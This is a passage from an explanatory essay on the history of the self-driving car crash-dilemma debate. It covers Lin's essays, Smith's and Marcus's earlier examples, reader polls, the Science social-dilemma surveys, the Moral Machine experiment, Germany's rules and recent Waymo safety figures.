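Gerdes calls the idea of a car deciding whose life is more valuable "deeply flawed". But he accepts that a car will do something in an unavoidable crash even if nobody designed its response, and his own rule decides in advance who should bear the danger. In most cases, the rule settles Lin's question without the car needing to know anyone's age.

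### The robotaxi record

According to Waymo's September 2026 figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as a percentage. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

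An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In San Francisco the difference was only 35%, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

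These rates limit how often a Waymo could have injured a pedestrian while avoiding someone else, but they don't show how often a car had to choose between victims. Waymo's safety page lists five crashes that injured pedestrians in 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, compared with about 66 expected for human drivers. Any crash in which a Waymo injured a pedestrian by swerving away from somebody else would be among the five, but a dilemma that ended without an injury would not. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes between vehicles, with 57 injury crashes against an expected 102. Lin feared that sudden braking would cause this type of crash, although the figures do not show who ran into whom.

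*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. She had got out of the last car in a queue of five in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and an SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Education Week (2026).

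Nothing in these accounts suggests a choice between victims. The car had no passenger to protect, and the queue of cars stood to the left. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, but the NTSB does not describe anyone the car spared by hitting the girl. Gerdes's rule would also require the car to brake in its lane.

The more important decision was how fast to drive past a queue of cars outside a school. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough around children at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limits (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Waymo's approximate speeds were 17 mph before braking and 6 mph at impact. On those figures, a car braking equally hard over the same distance from just under 16 mph would have stopped before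 it reached her, since √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9.

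## Did the essay start the public debate?

The essay did not start the public debate. Bryant Walker Smith published a crash dilemma for self-driving cars 19 months before the Atlantic essay, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, brought another to a large audience in November 2012. Lin had also discussed such a case in July 2013. The Atlantic essay added arguments that the earlier pieces lacked. But the surveys that later made the question famous came from psychologists and computer scientists, and their two main papers do not cite Lin.

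### Before October 2013

People close to Google's project had reportedly said that its car "always does the right thing". Smith replied in *Driving at Perfection*, in March 2012, with a case that has no obvious right answer. You are driving down a narrow mountain road between two big trucks when the brakes on the truck behind you fail. If you stay in your lane, the trucks will crush you. If you veer right, you go off a cliff, and if you veer left, you hit a motorcyclist. Smith thought that engineers, companies, regulators, lawyers or consumers might increasingly make these judgments ahead of time, "whether by act or omission", and asked who should decide.

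Smith had already made half of Lin's premeditation argument. He noticed that the decision would be made in an office instead of on the road, but he did not say that this makes anyone more to blame.

In Marcus's New Yorker essay, a car is crossing a bridge at 50 mph when a school bus carrying forty children gets in its way. The car can swerve, which may kill its owner, or keep going and endanger the children. Boing Boing's *Google’s driver-less cars and robot morality* (2012) reprinted the passage on 27 November. Slashdot's *How Do We Program Moral Machines?* (2012), a discussion on a technology news site, began the same day and drew 604 comments, many of them about lawsuits. One early commenter doubted that any company would want to be liable for every accident its cars ever had.

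Philosophers joined in. In a starker version of the choice on the blog PEA Soup, relayed by Reasonable Disagreement's *Moral Machines* (2012), you expect to die if you swerve, but if you brake, your airbag protects you and you expect to kill many of the children. Rough Type's *Moral code* replaced the bus with three children who end up in the road after a tussle. There was already a backlash. In an MIT Technology Review piece quoted in Experientia's *Morality, the next frontier in human-computer interaction*, John Pavlus wrote that designers, lawyers and consumers, not philosophers, would decide what passes for a moral machine.

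Lin's first essay on the subject came out in Wired on 30 July 2013. In its example, which also involves a school bus, a car on a narrow road detects that it is about to hit the bus head-on and swerves into a ditch or a tree, killing its passenger. Lin thought this was "probably the right thing to do", since it would save about thirty children. He was less comfortable with selling such a car to someone who did not know it would do this, because a passenger, unlike a driver who sacrifices herself, has not chosen the sacrifice.

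Much of the Wired essay is about a different problem, which has had far less attention. If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 road deaths in the United States each year, they might do it by saving 20,000 people who would have died and killing 4,000 who would have lived. In Lin's extreme version, the cars save all 32,000 but kill 31,000 others, and he doubted that the public would accept this for a net gain of 1,000 lives. He concluded that the exchange could still be defensible, because the present victims are also unlucky, and nobody has a right never to be in an accident.

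Lin thanks Smith and Gerdes for reviewing drafts of the essay and reports how Smith's audiences had reacted to a similar puzzle. The documented influence in 2013 therefore runs from Smith to Lin.

### What the Atlantic essay added

Several parts of the October essay had already appeared in the July one, including the comparison with a teenager's driving test, the driver who speeds in an emergency and the people who exploit a car's caution. The October essay added the tree branch example, the two versions of the trolley problem with the distinctions Lin draws from them, and the premeditation argument, which he used again in 2014 and 2016. He had also become more guarded. In July he said what the car should probably do about the bus, but in October he left the reader to choose between the adult and the child.

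Lin wrote in The Atlantic that most of the attention in robot ethics had so far gone to military drones. That may well have been true of academic work, but Marcus's readers had been arguing about autonomous cars for almost a year.

### Lin's later essays and the Robohub polls

In May 2014 Lin returned to Wired with "The Robot Car of Tomorrow May Just Be Programmed to Hit You". This essay describes a choice between hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet and one without, and another between hitting a small car and a sturdier one. Lin now put the premeditation argument much more strongly, as "the difference between premeditated murder and involuntary manslaughter". Slashdot's *Autonomous Car Ethics* drew 800 comments on the essay, and some commenters thought the car should just brake hard and not swerve, because a company could defend that in court. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes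 a passage in which Lin likened the software to the targeting algorithms of military weapons.

The clearest evidence that Lin prompted other people's work comes from Robohub, a robotics news site. Robohub's *Reader poll* (2014) names the May essay as its starting point. Two weeks later, Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) gave these results:

| What should the car do? | Two motorcyclists | SUV or compact car |
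|---|---|---|
| Brake and do nothing else | 45% | 37% |
| Have no ability to tell them apart | 30% | 25% |
| Hit the better-protected one | 2% | 20% |
| Hit the less protected one | 10% | 3% |

Asked about general rules, 52% of respondents favoured minimising overall harm. In the motorcycle case, that would usually mean hitting the rider with the helmet, which almost nobody wanted. Robohub combined the votes for braking, random choice and no detection, and concluded that 78% did not want the car to use certain data. That reads too much into the votes for braking, since people might choose it because it is predictable or makes any collision slower.

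A month earlier, the site had polled its readers on Jason Millar's Tunnel Problem. A child trips at the mouth of a narrow tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. In Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64% of about 110 respondents, most of them men, chose to hit the child. When asked who should decide, 44% named the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer.

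The figures of 44% and 12% appear again that August in Lin's (2014) *Here's a Terrible Idea*, which discusses cars that let their owners choose an ethics setting. One owner might have the car protect her above everyone else, and another might have it minimise total harm. Lin describes the 44% as people who preferred a personalised setting. If he was using the Robohub poll, as seems likely, his description goes a little beyond what its readers were asked, which was who should decide how a car responds at the tunnel.

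Lin was also talking to Google and several carmakers. BMW was the only one he knew of with an internal group on the ethics of autonomous cars, according to Stanford CIS's *Programming how self-driving cars handle dilemmas is a challenge*. These conversations show that companies were willing to listen to him, but not that any company changed its software as a result.

None of this can be credited to the Atlantic essay in particular. Slaw's column for lawyers does refer to it, and Basl and Behrends cite it to criticise it. Some of its arguments also reached philosophers and engineers through Lin's 2016 chapter.

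### The social dilemma

Lin wrote in 2013 that owners may reasonably expect a car to put their lives ahead of a stranger's. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) measured how strong that expectation is in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which Science published in June 2016. The researchers ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 and paid each participant 25 cents. All 1,928 participants lived in the United States, according to *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper.

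| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Likelihood of buying, with a family member on board: 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
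| 4 | 267 | Points for a car that kills its passenger to save ten: 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally enforcing such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Likelihood of buying: 59 without government regulation, 21 with it |

The scores in studies 3, 4 and 6 are medians out of about 100. Bonnefon and his colleagues call the pattern a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people to buy cars that minimise deaths but is tempted to buy a car that protects its own passengers. A government could require cars that minimise deaths, but if this put buyers off, people would go on driving themselves for longer, and the extra crashes could kill more people than the rule saved.

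That last step is the least certain, because it depends on people doing what they said in a survey they would do about a product nobody could yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion might change. Robotaxis also alter the problem, because their passengers do not buy the car or choose its software.

Lin's own preference is close to that of the participants in study 2. In Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, he objects to his car sacrificing him to save only one or two other people, but says it would be plainly wrong for the car to protect him no matter how many people died.

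The Science paper cites Goodall on unavoidable harm but does not cite Lin. Its answer to the objection that such cases are rare is nearly the same as Lin's. The researchers may have read him, but by 2015 they could have found the idea in many places.

Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon do not mention Lin in their account of how their research started. Caroline Lester's New Yorker article, *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, begins the story in November 2012, when Rahwan took Shariff for a ride in a driverless pod in Masdar City, Abu Dhabi. The two stayed in touch after Shariff moved away, and the ethics of self-driving cars became a regular subject of their calls with Bonnefon. During a week together in Boston in 2015, they had the idea for a much bigger survey.

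### The Moral Machine

That survey became the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they built it as a companion to the *Science* paper and that it crashed half an hour after its launch on 23 June 2016. It later spread through Reddit and videos by popular YouTubers.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported the results in Nature: 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A session consists of 13 dilemmas. In each, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The software varies nine things, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are inside the car, and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor the researchers calculated how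 much it changed a character's chances of survival, averaged over everything else. For age this is

ΔP = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old) = 0.49

One side or the other always dies, so a gap of 0.49 means players saved the younger side about three times out of four. Lin had asked whether it is better to save an adult or a child, and the public's answer was fairly clear. The other two strong preferences were for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

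Players of the Moral Machine hardly cared whether the car swerved or stayed on course, which surprised the researchers, according to Lester. This result need not undermine Lin's distinction between killing and letting die, because the car is in the position of Foot's tram driver, where the distinction does not count against swerving.

Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries into three clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The players chose to take part, and Lester reports that about 70% were male college graduates, so they do not represent their countries.

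A more basic limitation of the Moral Machine is that participants could not tell the car to stop. Some Reddit users complained about this at the time. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of research on these debates, describes a study in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even when this did not produce the best outcome. Robohub's readers had also tended to prefer this. The Moral Machine shows whom people would save if they had to choose, but it doesn't show that they want cars to make such choices.

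Awad and Dsouza say they never meant engineers to train cars on the data and only wanted to start a conversation. The Nature paper is more ambitious, ending with the hope that machines will "unerringly follow" the moral preferences that a community settles on. Neither it nor the Science paper lists any work by Lin in its references. Journalists did ask him for comment, and he told Scientific American, in *Survey Polls the World*, that the core problem would come up many times a day, "just not in a crazy crash dilemma". He thought the experiment was useful for finding out where people disagree.

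### Germany's rules

In 2017, before the Nature paper appeared, a German government commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published twenty rules for automated driving. The rules put human life before animal life, as the players of the Moral Machine did, but they prohibit any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable crash. They leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. They also forbid people who create a risk on the road from sacrificing those who have no part in it, which resembles Gerdes's rule.

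Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain that choice, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. Di Fabio was unmoved when Lester sent him the data. He told her that public opinion should make specialists think, but that their country's past makes Germans sensitive about sorting people. Even Shariff said the prejudices in the data suggested that "we shouldn't leave decisions completely in the hands of the demos".

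In 2021 Germany put the main points into its Road Traffic Act. A driverless car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if danger to people is unavoidable, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. In Lin's example of the adult and the child, software in Germany therefore may not take their ages into account.

### The complaint that the debate went wrong

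By the end of 2014, the question Smith heard most often from journalists, regulators and academics was whom an automated car should kill. An influential working group he belonged to had even briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated cars. In January 2015, Smith objected in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* that such dilemmas had been "overhyped". Tens of thousands of people were dying on American roads every year, and automated cars might one day prevent many of those deaths, but they would also kill people in the meantime. Smith thought the fundamental question was how safe the cars had to be before companies could sell them.

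Smith also advised that a car should drive carefully enough that dilemmas seldom arise. In an emergency, it could follow a few weighted rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in its lane. These rules would sometimes give the wrong result, but he would accept this if they brought the larger benefits sooner.

Smith had helped to start the discussion he was complaining about, though he had used his truck example to make a different point, that engineers should not assume they always know the right answer. He made the complaint more than a year before the Moral Machine brought the question to millions of people.

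Blaming Lin for the narrowing would be unfair. His first Wired essay was largely about Smith's kind of question, and much of the Atlantic essay isn't about trolleys. He kept raising other issues, such as whether companies might program cars to drive passengers past certain shops, an example in Stanford CIS's *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars*. But his most memorable cases were about choosing victims, and readers voted on those.

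Lin later moved closer to Smith's view. In Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, he calls the trolley problem "a great entry point and teaching tool" for engineers who have never studied ethics, but says its fame and whimsical tone can keep people from considering a wider range of problems.

### The question in 2026

Now that robotaxis carry passengers, most arguments about them are closer to Smith's question. Disputes in 2026 have been about blocked intersections, traffic violations and crash rates. NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica crash is about caution near a school, the kind of care Smith recommended in 2015.

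Researchers still study the older question. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in simulated traffic, notes that driverless cars already operate in some American cities and describes ethical decision-making as a core part of their design. Some scholars it cites favour a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's intuitions with experts' judgment. That method would be hard to apply to age, because most players of the Moral Machine wanted to save the young, while Germany's experts ruled out choosing by age.
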